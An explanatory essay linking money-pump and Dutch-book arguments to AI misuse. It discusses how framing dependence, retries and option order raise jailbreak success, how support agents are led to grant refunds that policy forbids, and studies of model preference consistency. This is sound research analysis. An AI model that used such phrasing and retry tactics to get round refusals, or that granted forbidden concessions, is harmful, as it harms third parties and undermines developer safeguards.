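# Whether inconsistent preferences make AI systems easier for outsiders to misuse

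## Background: coherent preferences and the money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with a sure loss, even though the agent finds each trade acceptable. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Philosophers and economists have used the idea since the 1950s to argue that preferences should be consistent in certain ways, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can end up paying for nothing. Writers on AI safety later used the argument to predict how very capable AI systems would behave. It also bears on misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to harm others against its developer's intentions, because the inconsistency that costs an agent money might also let an outsider steer it. Judging whether it would requires some decision theory and a rough idea of how current AI systems come to refuse harmful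 requests.

### Preference and expected utility

A preference is a comparison between options. Most philosophers understand it as a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) instead treats it as a disposition to choose, because he wants to predict what machines will do without taking a view on whether they have mental states. His definition is more convenient for AI systems.

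Expected utility theory extends preference to risky options. Bales starts with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected value of £3. The theory keeps this arithmetic but replaces pounds with utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and replaces known chances with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a* and possible states of the world *s*:

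EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(outcome of *a* in *s*), summed over all the states *s*

The utilities come from preferences over lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a guaranteed holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

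In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as it chooses as if it did.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange, and whom a slightly better apple would not sway, violates this axiom. Had she been merely indifferent, the better apple would have settled it.
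- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Anyone who ranks heights this way (Alice over Bob, Bob over Carol, so Alice over Carol) is using the same structure.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse. Many people say they would accept no risk of death whatever for $10, which violates the axiom, though the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.
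- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who takes a certain $1 million over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million, violates it. The second pair is just the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each side.

Preferences or choices are coherent if they satisfy these axioms and incoherent if they don't. Incoherence in this sense is common and need not look foolish. Many people have the preferences in the last example, and some decision theorists defend them.

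### A money pump, step by step

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It holds A and will pay £1 for any swap that gets it something it prefers. A trader who knows this offers it three swaps in turn.

| Swap | Why the agent accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | It prefers C to A | £1 |
| C for B | It prefers B to C | £2 |
| B for A | It prefers A to B | £3 |

The agent now holds A again but is £3 poorer, and the trader can start over. Nobody lied to the agent or forced it to trade. The exact price matters little, because the argument requires only that an agent would give up some amount, however small, to get an option it strictly prefers.

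Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes the money pump as a job negotiation in which a candidate pays a dean $20 three times to exchange contracts and ends up with the original one. He traces the first example to a 1955 publication by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, and the term "money pump" to 1965. He also shows how an ordinary person could have cyclic preferences. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers the cup with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

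An agent open to a money pump has what may be called sure-loss exploitability. The loss is its own, measured by its own standards.

### Dutch books, the counterpart for beliefs

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, as a money pump does through a series of trades. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.51 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.51 that it will not. If she prices bets by her beliefs, she will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. She will have spent $1.02 on two tickets that together pay $1, whatever the weather. The figures come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. If her degrees of belief had summed to 0.98 instead, a bookmaker could have made two cents by buying both tickets from her.

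The general result goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. If an agent's betting odds break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a net loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955. If the odds obey those laws, no set of bets guarantees such a loss, given some restrictions on which bets count.

However, the "sure loss" happens only if someone places the bets and they pay out, and the agent can refuse to bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would hand the incoherent agent a sure gain. The effect of incoherence therefore depends on who uses it and for what purpose.

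### What the arguments assume

The money pump in the table works only on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards. It foresees that if it ever holds B, it will pay to return to A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A, which it likes less than C, so it refuses. The agent makes only the first swap, paying £1 for C, which it prefers to A, so the pump fails.

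Gustafsson accepts this and changes the order of the offers. The trader first asks for a small payment to go away and leave the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses that too, C for A. Working backwards, the agent sees that it would accept C at the last step. Refusing B at the middle step would therefore leave it with C, and since it prefers B to C, it would take B. This means that if it refuses to pay at the start, it will end up with B. It prefers A less the small fee to B, so it pays to keep what it already had. In this version the agent is exploited because it looks ahead, and a longer sequence built on the same plan can bring its total payment above $1 million.

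The same method works against violations of independence. The person in the earlier example prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of giving her a coin toss for $3 million, so her overall chance of winning the money is one in three. The trader asks for a small fee to leave her alone. If she refuses and the ticket yields the coin toss, he will offer her $1 million in exchange for it, and she knows that she would accept. Refusing the fee therefore means taking a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which at this point she likes less than her ticket. She pays the fee, although she could have kept the ticket for free by turning down both offers.

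An agent could avoid the money pump by adopting a plan ("accept no offers") and keeping to it even when a later offer looks attractive, which philosophers call resolute choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that an agent that follows its plan against its preference at the time is acting irrationally, while one that changes its preferences to suit the plan has conceded that the old ones were at fault. That may be right about rationality, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting how a machine will behave, since a developer who wants a system to keep to a policy can try to build it that way, whether or not keeping to it is rational.

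The last requirement for a money pump is a trader to exploit the agent. Gustafsson thinks it does not matter whether one is likely to turn up, because a preference that would force an agent into a bad bargain in some possible situation is defective in every situation. Bales is asking what real systems will be like, and for that question the likelihood matters a good deal. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do it. Someone hoping to exploit a system's odd preferences about a rare mineral, for instance, needs access to the mineral.

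Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole set-up beforehand, because losing to someone who knows more does not show that the agent's preferences are bad. If a system loses only because its opponent hid what was coming, the cause may be missing information rather than its preferences.

### Why these are not theorems

Discussions of AI often conflate the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with money-pump arguments. The theorem links the four axioms to expected utility and contains nothing about traders, losses or exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they rely on assumptions that someone could reasonably reject. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose objection Bales cites, has made this point against AI safety writers who appeal to "coherence theorems". He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to choose something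 worse than it could have had.

His main target is completeness. The person who cannot rank an apple against an orange could trade a good apple for an orange, then trade the orange for a slightly bruised apple. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something plainly worse than what she started with. She did not have to make the second trade, though, and Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she refuses the bruised apple because she has already given up the good one. She never has to act against a preference, because she did not prefer the bruised apple to the orange.

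Gustafsson agrees that this short sequence does not force a loss, but he constructs a longer one that he thinks does. His argument relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which only the options still open should count at any choice. The good apple is no longer an option, so under this principle a policy that keeps track of it is hard to justify. The whole dispute depends on this principle. Bales wants to model how an AI system behaves, and he suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose, but he does not defend the claim at length. Thornley's position seems stronger for machines, because it would not be strange to build a system that remembers what it has turned down, and that memory protects the system from the loss.

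Gustafsson notes that his argument for transitivity relies on completeness, that his argument for the full independence axiom relies on both, and that his argument for continuity relies on all the other axioms. The money pump against an outright cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, does not need completeness, and neither does the example of the fee for the lottery ticket. The objection to completeness therefore leaves the best-known cases of exploitation intact, but it weakens support for the broader claim that any agent able to avoid sure losses must be an expected utility maximiser.

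No sure-loss argument supports the continuity axiom. This is Bales's main reason for rejecting the claim that a money pump supports every axiom, and Gustafsson himself says that his argument for continuity is only "almost" a money pump. Consider an agent that will accept no chance of some disaster, however small. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, another to remove a 1% risk, another at 0.1%, and so on without end. Each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss, even if the spending looks extravagant. Bales doubts that adversaries could gain much from such preferences. If someone promised to advance a goal in return for £100, an agent that placed infinite value on that goal would still have to consider whether the promise was a lie and whether the £100 would do more for the goal elsewhere.

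### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

The AI systems are mostly language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. This includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for help with serious harm. Refusal is a learned tendency rather than a programmed rule, and it may not hold when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly.

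## From losing money to being steered: the argument and its premises

People call an agent "exploitable" whether it is money-pumped or jailbroken, but the word covers three separate things: a sure loss to the agent, an outsider's control over what the agent does, and harm to third parties. A jailbreak doesn't much resemble a money pump, because the model pays nothing and anyone who does lose is usually outside the conversation.

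### Loss, control and harm

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a reference article on AI alignment, describes a traveller with cyclic preferences among three cities, who takes three $50 taxi rides and ends up where she started. Nobody planned the journey for her. If she had cycled, she would have lost time instead of money, and nobody would have gained from it. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) uses "exploited" only when the agent's loss is someone else's gain, so by that definition the cyclist would suffer a sure loss without being exploited.

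An outsider can also control an agent without making anyone worse off. Suppose a booking assistant rates two restaurants as equally good and always picks the one its user mentions first. A user who wants Thai food mentions the Thai restaurant first and gets it. The assistant has some steerability, the degree to which an outsider can choose what a system does by choosing how, or in what order, to ask. The assistant is still coherent, because an agent that is indifferent between two options may break the tie in any way.

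An agent can harm third parties even when it loses nothing and no outsider controls it. For example, a factory controller that does exactly what its designers specified may still poison a river if they forgot to mention the discharge.

Misuse means controlling an agent in a way that harms others, and it doesn't require the agent to lose anything. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) studies language models that handle refunds, rebookings and billing disputes for companies. A small fraction of users can get concessions that company policy forbids, and other people bear the cost. Zhang ran 100 attack scripts covering 10 kinds of service against five widely used models, and found airline support the easiest to exploit. The agent has no money of its own, so it can grant an improper refund without losing anything by its own standards.

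### The argument

The argument from inconsistency to misuse concerns a benign system, meaning one that has no harmful aims of its own and declines a harmful request when someone puts it plainly. This is a low bar. A benign system may still comply with the same request in other words, and it need not care whether people get hurt. The argument has five premises:

1. The system's choices depend on features that should not matter, such as the wording of a request.
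2. An adversary can find and use those features.
3. Doing so yields actions that the adversary wants, not just erratic ones.
4. A coherent system with the same benign aims would resist better.
5. The actions can do serious harm.

If all five premises are true, incoherence makes a benign system easier to misuse, and the misuse is serious. Premises 1 to 3 together mean that an adversary can steer the system, and premise 5 means that the steering is dangerous. Only premise 4 identifies incoherence as the cause. If premise 4 were false and the others true, people could still misuse the system, but making it more coherent would not help.

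### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 would be false of a system that gave the same answer however people asked, or one whose answers changed only in response to relevant differences between requests. For example, a courier with a parcel and someone who has just described a grudge might both ask for a stranger's address, and a system that treats them differently is using relevant information.

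Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that even a superintelligent system could still have weaknesses like a dependence on irrelevant features. He defines these as weaknesses that design or training can introduce, that persist over time, that cause failures in unusual situations, and that do little damage in ordinary ones. Good everyday performance would then be poor evidence that a system has no such weakness. Casper supports the hypothesis with a survey of puzzles from decision theory rather than with experiments, and he says that it would be refuted by a demonstration that people could rarely or never build superintelligent systems with these weaknesses.

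Premise 2 would fail if the search took too many attempts, or if the developer noticed the search and stopped it. Arbital gives a more general reason for doubt. If humans can predict a particular incoherence, a very capable agent can presumably predict it too, and remove it. An adversary would then have nothing easy to find, provided that the agent or its developer had a reason to remove the incoherence.

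An adversary might also disrupt a system without getting anything useful out of it, in which case premise 3 would be false. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divide a model's errors into bias, the tendency to repeat the same mistake, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of error that comes from variance, from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for perfectly inconsistent ones. This measure is unrelated to the axioms of expected utility. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question from models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned or acted for longer. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures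 may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An adversary with only one attempt at something irreversible could make little use of such a failure.

However, some of the variance they measured may have come from the input. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each repetition put a different random set of worked examples before the question. If the examples affect the answer, an adversary who chooses them can use them to influence it, although their effect looks like noise when they are drawn at random. Even pure randomness helps an adversary who can retry and recognise a success. The findings therefore count against premise 3 mainly where the adversary can't choose the input, can't retry, or can't recognise a success.

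A predictable system is easier for an outsider to steer. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of electricity markets in which software sets output and prices by known criteria. The owner of a power plant or a power line can schedule maintenance to push prices in its favour, which Manheim says Enron did, legally. This works because the owner can predict how the software will respond, and it doesn't require the software to have cyclic preferences. The case supports premise 3, since the outsider gets what it wants, but it is awkward for premise 4, since the software's consistency helps the outsider use it.

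Another problem with premise 4 is that the axioms of expected utility place very few limits on what an agent may care about. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. The creature is coherent, because the axioms allow it to care about the day of the week. By the same reasoning, a system that cared about the wording of a request could satisfy every axiom and still comply when the request was worded the right way. For premise 4 to be plausible, "coherent" has to include invariance across contexts, meaning that the system gives the same answer to the same request however it is worded and whatever came before.

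Casper describes another agent whose coherence doesn't protect it. The agent follows causal decision theory, which tells it to choose the act it expects to cause the best results. A very accurate predictor offers it two boxes, with −$1 in the one it predicts the agent will take and $3 in the other. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $3, it expects to gain 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = $1. It plays, loses $1, and on Casper's account will play again. A real system might notice after a few rounds that it always loses. Still, the agent maximises expected utility by its own calculation, and it loses because of how it reasons about the predictor, not because its preferences are cyclic. Experiments are needed to find out whether coherent systems resist misuse any better in practice.

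Premise 5 would be false of a system with little power, or one that gave adversaries only what they could easily get elsewhere. Zhang's refunds lose money but are not a catastrophe. A steered system could do much more harm if it had dangerous knowledge or permission to operate important equipment.

### Five phrasings of one request

A small invented example shows how inconsistency could help an adversary, and how easy it is to confuse it with other faults. Suppose there are five ways of phrasing the same harmful request, and a model complies with them 2, 2, 5, 10 and 61 percent of the time. A user who picks a phrasing at random meets the average:

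(2 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 61) / 5 = 16 percent

An adversary who picks the best phrasing meets 61 percent.

The adversary can also ask more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Three tries at 61 percent give 1 − 0.39³, or about 94 percent. The table compares this model with two others that treat all five phrasings alike.

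| Compliance by phrasing | One try, random phrasing | One try, best phrasing | Three tries, best phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5, 10 and 61% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| 16% for all five | 16% | 16% | 41% |
| 2% for all five | 2% | 2% | 6% |

The jump from 16 to 61 percent in the top row comes from framing dependence, which means choosing differently when descriptions differ only in ways that should not matter. This helps someone who knows which phrasing to use. The rise from 16 to 41 percent in the middle row comes from randomness, which helps anyone who can repeat the request, even in the same words. The difference between the middle and bottom rows comes from a bad average, since a model that complies 16 percent of the time is too compliant whoever is asking.

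These faults can occur separately. A model that always refused four of the phrasings and always complied with the fifth would have no randomness. Repeating a refused phrasing would never work, but an adversary who knew the fifth would always succeed. A model that complied 61 percent of the time with all five would have no framing dependence, yet it would be just as useful to the adversary as the uneven model and far more dangerous when used by a casual user. Consistency helps only if the compliance rate is low. At a uniform 2 percent, the adversary would need 140 tries for the same 94 percent chance of success.

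The adversary might not know at first which phrasing works best. With only five phrasings, this hardly matters, because trying each once gives a 68 percent chance of at least one success. Real requests can be worded in far more than five ways, so the search could take much longer. The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. A developer can limit the number of tries by suspending an account after a few suspicious requests. This helps more against an adversary who relies on randomness than against one who already knows the best phrasing.

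Published attack success rates can hide these distinctions. An attack success rate is usually the share of attempts in which a model complies with a harmful request, but some researchers count a request as a success if any one of many attempts gets through. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier comparison in which one method scored 89 percent and another scored 31 percent. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the other had one. A request that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method was better.

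An average can also hide large differences between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 requests to two versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, while varying how random the replies were. The average success rate on a single try stayed near 20 percent except at the most random settings. As randomness increased, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them moved from almost no chance to a small one. The share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries therefore rose, so the risk from a persistent attacker grew even though the single-try average barely moved.

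### Who would exploit an advanced AI

A common objection to money-pump arguments is that nobody is around to offer an advanced AI the trades that would exploit its incoherent preferences, so it loses little by having them. Companies function well with such preferences. A three-person board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when each member's preferences are transitive, yet boards still vote by majority.

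This is a good objection to the prediction that advanced AI will become coherent in order to avoid losses, but a much weaker one to the argument about misuse. Writers on money pumps had to imagine the trader, whereas a company that offers an AI system to the public has real users, and some of them want to do harm. A small fraction is enough, as in Zhang's customer-service cases. These users need access to the system but no goods to trade. They may want only one success, while a trader who makes £1 per swap has to keep trading. And a system that serves the public can't refuse all dealings, as a cautious gambler can, without becoming useless.

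Real adversaries do have one disadvantage, which is that they have to discover what works, while the trader in the example is assumed to know the agent's preferences. The remaining objection is therefore a doubt about premise 2. Adversaries can reduce the effort by sharing what they find, although a widely shared phrasing is also easier for the developer to notice and block.

### Whether an incoherent agent has reason to change

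Arbital predicts that optimisation will remove visible waste. The traveller who spends $150 going in a circle may notice and stop. If the traveller is software, its programmers may notice and change it. The lost money is reason enough to do so, even for people who don't care about rationality itself. Grace adds that coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; primary author Grace) describes what an agent would need to do to correct its inconsistent preferences. It would have to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to prioritize the problem, regard that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent could easily fail to regard the loss as a reason. If it has paid £3 to go from A back to A, it has also made three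 swaps that it liked, and it might conclude that £3 was a fair price for three improvements.

Grace doubts that a genuinely incoherent creature must want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that in practice such creatures often do. A passage in *A confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong forum discussion, goes further and says that an agent that likes the cycle itself is rational under orthodox decision theory, even if it pays each time around. Grace similarly argues that an airline hasn't money-pumped a person who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, because she wanted the trip.

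This reply is hard to answer if only the agent loses, because an agent that spends its own money and doesn't object to the result isn't making an obvious mistake. The reply matters much less when other people bear the harm, since they have grounds to complain whether or not the agent minds. In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worth no more than the original $5 membership. Even if the program has no reason to change its behavior, the user and the developer have reason to change it. AI Impacts points out that their reason may have little to do with coherence. They want the program to do what they want, and they would be just as keen to correct an expensive mistake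 if the program made it consistently.

When inconsistent preferences harm others instead of the system itself, the system also has less incentive to correct them. Arbital acknowledges that its argument may not cover incoherence that does the agent no damage, since removing it might not be worth even a tiny amount of computing power. Openness to jailbreaks could well be incoherence of this kind. A system might learn to avoid every money pump because losing money sets back its goals, yet remain just as steerable because helping a stranger commit fraud doesn't set them back.

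Whether a system has its own reason to resist misuse depends on how benign it is. If it merely lacks harmful aims, it loses nothing by its own standards when someone misuses it. If it also wants people not to come to harm, misuse is a loss by those standards, and it has the same kind of reason to guard against a cleverly worded request as the traveller has to stop taking taxis. The five-premise argument assumes only the first kind of system, which leaves the developer to fix the problem. The developer's incentives depend on who bears the loss. An airline whose assistant grants improper refunds loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to investigate. A developer whose model helps someone defraud strangers may never hear about it, and pays for the damage only if customers, courts or regulators force it to.

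## Which inconsistencies capable AI systems still have

The main argument for expecting capable AI systems to be hard to exploit is that customers pay for competence, and an agent that keeps accepting sure losses isn't very competent. This gives developers a reason to fix exploitable inconsistencies, though they may have little reason to fix ones that harm only strangers. Bales reconstructs the argument in terms of optimisation power, the work and resources that go into making a system capable. Engineers will put a great deal of effort into advanced AI, and companies will keep and fund the systems that perform best and drop the others. AI systems will probably help too, by producing training data or finding better training methods. If being exploitable makes a system worse at its job, all this effort should remove that weakness.

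### How far competence goes

Bales thinks the argument shows much less than it seems to, because coherence has drawbacks. The effort spent on coherence could instead go into teaching the system how financial markets work, which might protect its money better. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable for an agent that distinguishes very many possible states of the world. Distinguishing fewer states makes the calculation manageable but leaves out details that may matter. Greater intelligence might even make coherence harder to achieve. Bales notes that people violate the axioms in various ways while many animals come close to satisfying them, perhaps because people have finer-grained preferences, which can conflict in more ways.

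Inconsistent preferences cause a stranger problem when a system helps build its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to drop at least one of these. If the successor ends up preferring A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. The older system prefers C to A, so it will see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

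Bales keeps the weaker claim that optimisation will push advanced systems closer to coherence, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring about misuse. Complaints and tests will reveal faults that annoy ordinary customers, but a fault that appears only when somebody looks for it may cause the developer no trouble until then.

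Casper hypothesises that superintelligent systems could retain faults of this kind, which he calls Achilles heels. Training might not remove them if they hardly affect ordinary performance.

In one of Casper's examples, an experimenter puts an agent to sleep and tosses a coin. He wakes the agent once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing its memory of the first waking before the second. Before the toss, he offers a bet that loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails. At each waking, he offers another that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. An agent that always puts the chance of heads at one half, and considers only what the current bet will cause, accepts every offer. It loses $2 whether the coin lands heads (−13 + 11) or tails (16 − 9 − 9). Casper suggests that training could produce this habit by rewarding the agent for one correct guess per experiment instead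 of one per waking, and the habit would do no harm in other situations.

A language model is more likely than a person to face a series of offers without access to the earlier ones. It usually starts each conversation with no memory of any other, so someone can make each offer in a new conversation.

### Why next-word prediction can produce contradictions

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models must be incoherent across separate conversations, however capable they become. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The system then either outputs the most probable word, which Goldstein calls greedy selection, or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

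Suppose that A and B can't both be true. When asked whether A is true, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.6, and it does the same for B. It should then give "yes" a probability of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 when asked whether A or B is true. Under greedy selection, which always picks the likelier answer, the model answers no, no and yes, and these three answers contradict one another.

Choices can go wrong in the same way. Goldstein imagines a model whose probabilities reflect uncertainty over four orders of preference:

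| Order, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

Suppose someone asks a model, in separate conversations, to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A. The preference orders that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. Greedy selection, which always picks the more probable answer, therefore produces a full cycle, and a trader can charge for each swap. The probabilities work like the votes of the three-person board with cyclic preferences. If the model instead draws its answers at random, a trader can exploit it with even less disagreement among the orders, because a model that sometimes picks B over C and sometimes C over B can end up paying for the swap in both directions.

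Goldstein's Dutch book shows more clearly that the problem comes from greedy selection, which takes the likeliest figure for each question. The model assigns probabilities to three hypotheses about the chances of A and B, which again cannot both happen. The first hypothesis has a probability of 0.4 and puts A at 30%, B at 40% and "A or B" at 70%. The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and disagree about A and B, but both put "A or B" at 30%. Greedy selection therefore gives 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". If the model uses these figures to price tickets that pay $100, it will buy the first two for $70 in total and sell the third for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts would average the hypotheses and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up correctly.

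The argument assumes semantic coherence, Goldstein's term for a model's probabilities following the meanings of the questions. For example, "yes" to "is A true?" must be exactly as likely as "no" to "is A not true?". A model that broke this rule could avoid the contradiction by giving "no" the higher probability on "A or B" as well as on A and on B. A model could also avoid it by giving every answer a probability of 0 or 1. Goldstein replies that training works against both, because it rewards accurate predictions of human text. People who accept A tend to accept "A or B" too, and text rarely leaves only one possible next word.

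These replies describe pressures but don't show that the escapes are impossible. The examples also work only if the model is quite uncertain. If one order of preference had a probability of 0.95, greedy selection would follow it every time and no cycle would appear. A model that writes out a calculation before answering may likewise end up nearly certain of the result. Goldstein leaves open how common the failures are in choices between actions. His argument is more useful for identifying where inconsistency is likely, which is in close decisions that a model makes separately.

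Goldstein also allows an exception for a single conversation, where the text that the model continues includes its earlier answers. A very capable model that had already put A at 30% and B at 40% could be certain that "A or B" must be 70%. He calls this a context agent, which may be coherent during the conversation but disappears when it ends. This coherence offers little protection against an adversary who can start a new conversation whenever the earlier answers get in the way.

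Goldstein thinks exploitability could be a safeguard, since people might use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI. Casper likewise thinks that some Achilles heels could help contain advanced systems. But anyone who learned of such a weakness could use it to control the system, not only well-meaning people.

### Twelve models choose between portfolios

Experiments can measure how often models contradict themselves. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models that were available in June 2026. Seven had published weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In a typical question, the model had to choose between two investment portfolios, labelled A and B, by answering with a single letter. One portfolio had an expected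 return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and the other had 12% and 20%. They read the probability of each letter directly from the open models and mostly estimated it for the commercial ones by repeating the question.

They scored each model on six diagnostics, where 1 means no violation:

| Diagnostic | What it checks | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the allowed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
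| Monotonicity | It prefers a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through a point of indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Its rankings of three portfolios don't form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It splits its choices evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The odds between two portfolios stay the same when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

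Despite its name, the last diagnostic doesn't test the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is about mixing lotteries.

Preference cycles were rare. Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity. The exception, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored 0.857, which means that about one in seven groups of three options formed a cycle. On this evidence, a trader looking for cycles to exploit with the textbook money pump would usually not find them. All twelve models were also averse to risk, to degrees that differed by a factor of nearly four.

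The way the portfolios were presented did affect the models' choices. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning they nearly always picked the same letter when the two portfolios were identical. Even the best score, 0.836, corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Buchanan and Foster point out that a bias between identical portfolios does no harm, so they also showed the seven open models pairs of different portfolios in both orders. They counted how often a model picked the same position both times rather than the same portfolio. This happened in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, in 14% of those where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standards.

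The zero matters as much as the 42% because an adversary who can only reorder the options gains nothing when the model clearly prefers the harmless one. To benefit from reordering, the adversary has to find a decision that is already close or make one close.

Adding a third portfolio, worse than the original two, changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other. Lower scores on this diagnostic mean larger changes. In a single comparison, a score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, and Gemma 4's average of 0.122 would correspond to a factor of about fifteen. The models' rankings were much more stable than the strength of their preferences, so the effect on choices was again largest where the options were close.

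Wording also mattered for some models. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open models with the same figures in a compact table. The smaller Llama model's estimated risk aversion fell by a factor of about 60, leaving the model almost indifferent to risk, while Gemma 4's estimate hardly changed. In such cases the preference itself depends on framing. This is a bigger concern than a bias between identical options, because a model can rank portfolios without cycles under each wording and still rank them differently from one wording to the other.

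### Why rare cycles and common order effects are compatible

Buchanan and Foster averaged each model's responses to the two orders before calculating the transitivity scores, which cancels the effect of position. A real user or trader, however, presents the options in one order at a time. Suppose a model has no cycle in its averaged preferences but favours whatever comes first. A trader with three portfolios of nearly equal value could always list first the one he wants to sell, and might get the model to pay for a series of swaps that ends with the portfolio it started with. Nobody ran such trades in this experiment, but the 14% figure suggests that position can outweigh a real difference in value, as this scheme would require.

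The measured inconsistencies occur in close decisions, as Goldstein expects, but they seem to have a different cause. In his account, a system contradicts itself because it has to pick one answer from a range of sensible ones. The models tested were instead responding to the order of the options, which no sensible preference would take into account.

The test covers single letters and choices about money, and the models answered without reasoning first. But Buchanan and Foster also asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The position effect grew in all four, though it reversed direction in one, and it grew more than the influence of the portfolios' actual values did. This suggests that not every kind of reasoning fixes the problem, but we can infer little from it about larger models with extensive training in reasoning.

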